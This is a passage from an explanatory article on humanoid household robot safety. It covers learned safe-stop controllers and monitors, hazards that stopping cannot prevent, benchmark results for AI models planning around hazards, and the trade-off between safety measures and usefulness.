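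Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. That would rule out almost any housework with people in the room. His company sells wheeled robots, so he has an interest in this argument, but the physics is sound. A robot on a wide wheeled base couldn't climb stairs, but it wouldn't fall over just because it lost power.

A commenter on Brooks's essay, apparently from Agility Robotics, replied that companies can already keep humanoids in enclosed work areas. The commenter called a 24-month plan for a factory robot that can leave its enclosure "conservative". Brooks advised against expecting it that soon.

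The commenter also wrote that early versions of Agility's robots had fibreglass springs, while newer ones use motors to imitate springs. The newer robots are easier to build and control, but their motors stop acting as springs if they lose power.

### Teaching a humanoid when to stop

Several teams are trying to make humanoids stop more reliably. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) trained one controller to bring a G1 humanoid to a standstill and two networks to estimate whether it will succeed. If both networks predict success over the last five control steps (a tenth of a second), the robot tries to stop upright; otherwise, its motors only slow the fall.

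In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded in 96.4% of about 180,000 attempts that began in the middle of varied human movements, which is only 1.4 nines. Its lowest fall rate in any simulated comparison was 1.3%. If each household robot had to stop once an hour and fell in 1.3% of those stops, the fleet would have 1,300 falls a day.

In a test, the two networks wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that would have ended in a fall. They also rejected about 10% of the stops that would have worked, and in those cases the robot would have gone down unnecessarily.

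Long and colleagues then made 150 attempts on a real robot, 30 for each of five movements. The robot failed in 28 of the 30 attempts at the hardest movement and in six of the 120 attempts at the other four. These counts are uncertain because the team had not recorded the robot's position and inferred the failures from the networks' output.

Another approach is to stop the robot before it gets into a position it can't recover from. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to monitor continuously whether the robot could still stop safely. On a real G1 humanoid, it correctly identified 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones.

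In simulation, a stricter setting caught 99.4% of the unsafe states. Sun and colleagues overstate this result when they say that detecting more than 99% fundamentally satisfies the risk reduction required for SIL 2, a grade roughly equivalent to PL d. If a robot entered an unsafe state once an hour and the monitor missed 0.6% of these states, the robot would have about 0.006 dangerous failures per hour, roughly 6,000 times the PL d limit.

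Research on stopping has therefore made humanoids less likely to fall, but it has also put more learned networks into the safety function. Engineers have to test these networks as thoroughly as any other unproven safety component.

### Harms that stopping can't prevent

A household robot that moves slowly and touches nobody can still harm someone by giving them the wrong pills, and the person may not become ill until later. A collision detector wouldn't catch this mistake, but a barcode reader that compares the package with the prescription could prevent many such mistakes.

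If the robot leaves a stove on, stopping the robot can make things worse, because it won't come back to turn the stove off. A stove with its own timer and heat sensor can switch itself off even if the robot has broken down.

When a robot fails while holding something, the safe reaction depends on what it is holding. A gripper that stays closed without power won't drop a pan of hot oil, but it could trap someone's fingers. Brooks expects people to want humanoids that help elderly people stand up. If such a robot suddenly lets go, the person may fall, and if it freezes, they may be stuck halfway out of bed. A robot that does many jobs may therefore need a different safe state for each one.

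Separate devices can prevent some of these harms, but only those that somebody has anticipated. For the rest, the robot has to recognise a danger and change its plan. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how well general AI models can do this for a simulated robot. For each task, the models chose from skills such as grasping, pouring and asking for help. In ten of the tasks, the robot faced a hazard but could still finish safely, for example by moving a power strip before watering a plant.

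The best model, GPT-4o, completed 82% of these hazardous tasks, but only 64% safely. The other four completed between 12% and 40% safely. All five models date from 2024, so newer ones may do much better. But even 64% may be too high, because the benchmark checks safety only in the final state and can miss a danger along the way. It also lets the model ask a simulated person to remove the hazard. Without that option, no model safely completed either of the two hazardous tasks near people.

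The models often recognised the danger but still ended the task in an unsafe state. In a task that involved cutting fruit near a person, GPT-4o mini identified the hazard in all 100 attempts, but it never asked for help and ended every attempt in an unsafe state. GPT-4o also identified the hazard in all 100, asked for help in 88 and finished 80 safely.

Better manual skill can make a robot more dangerous. When Zhang and colleagues made the watering can easier to grasp, GPT-4o mini's success at watering the plant rose from 64% to 100%, but its rate of safe success fell from 36% to zero because it no longer dealt with the power strip. A manufacturer that improves only task success could therefore cause more accidents.

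### What safety costs in usefulness

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) argues that developers should report how often a robot falls back on its safety measures as well as how often it collides, because a robot that avoids harm by constantly stopping is not useful. False stops can add up quickly with Sun and colleagues' monitor. The last two columns apply the monitor's simulated results to a household robot that does 100 safe tasks a day, assuming one check per task and five minutes of help after each false stop.

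| Unsafe states caught | Safe states allowed | False stops per day | Help per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.4% | 62% | 38 | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 96.5% | 88% | 12 | 58 minutes |
| 94.1% | 94% | 6 | 32 minutes |
| 81.5% | 99% | 1 | 6 minutes |

At the strictest setting, helping the robot would take almost as long as the 3 hours and 20 minutes of work it saves. A real monitor makes many checks per task, which could cause more false stops. But the robot could often continue by itself after a few seconds. *Calibrated Predictive Safety* proposes that a stopped robot first back up to its last safe position, then look for a new plan, and call a remote helper only if both fail.

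Telling an AI model to be careful can also lead it to leave more tasks unfinished. Zhang and colleagues added safety warnings to the instructions for four hazardous tasks. For GPT-4o, the share of attempts that ended safely but unfinished rose from 7% to 52%, and safe successes fell by 38 percentage points. The same kind of warning raised safe successes by 28 points for a smaller model, Qwen 7B, so developers have to measure the effect for each model.

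Manufacturers can also restrict what the robot does. If ten of the 100 daily tasks involve heat, blades or medicines, the owner loses only 20 minutes of saved work a day by leaving them out, and doing so removes many of the harms that stopping can't prevent. But five independent restrictions that each rule out 10% of tasks would leave a general-purpose robot with only 59% of them, mostly chores such as folding laundry and picking up toys.

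Restricting where and when the robot works can be just as effective. A robot that cleans the kitchen while the family is out can't hit anyone, but nobody will be there to notice a flood. If it works while people are at home, a sensor at the kitchen door could stop it before anyone comes within reach. Detecting that someone has come through a door is much easier than predicting where their hand will be in 0.4 seconds. This approach would work better in a closed kitchen at night than in an open-plan apartment on a Saturday morning.

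A restriction is only as reliable as the part that enforces it. If a vision network has to recognise every knife before the robot can refuse to pick one up, safety again depends on an unproven network. A lock on the knife drawer or a temperature sensor in the gripper is much easier to test. An arm too weak to crush a finger needs no recognition, but it is also too weak to carry a laundry basket upstairs.
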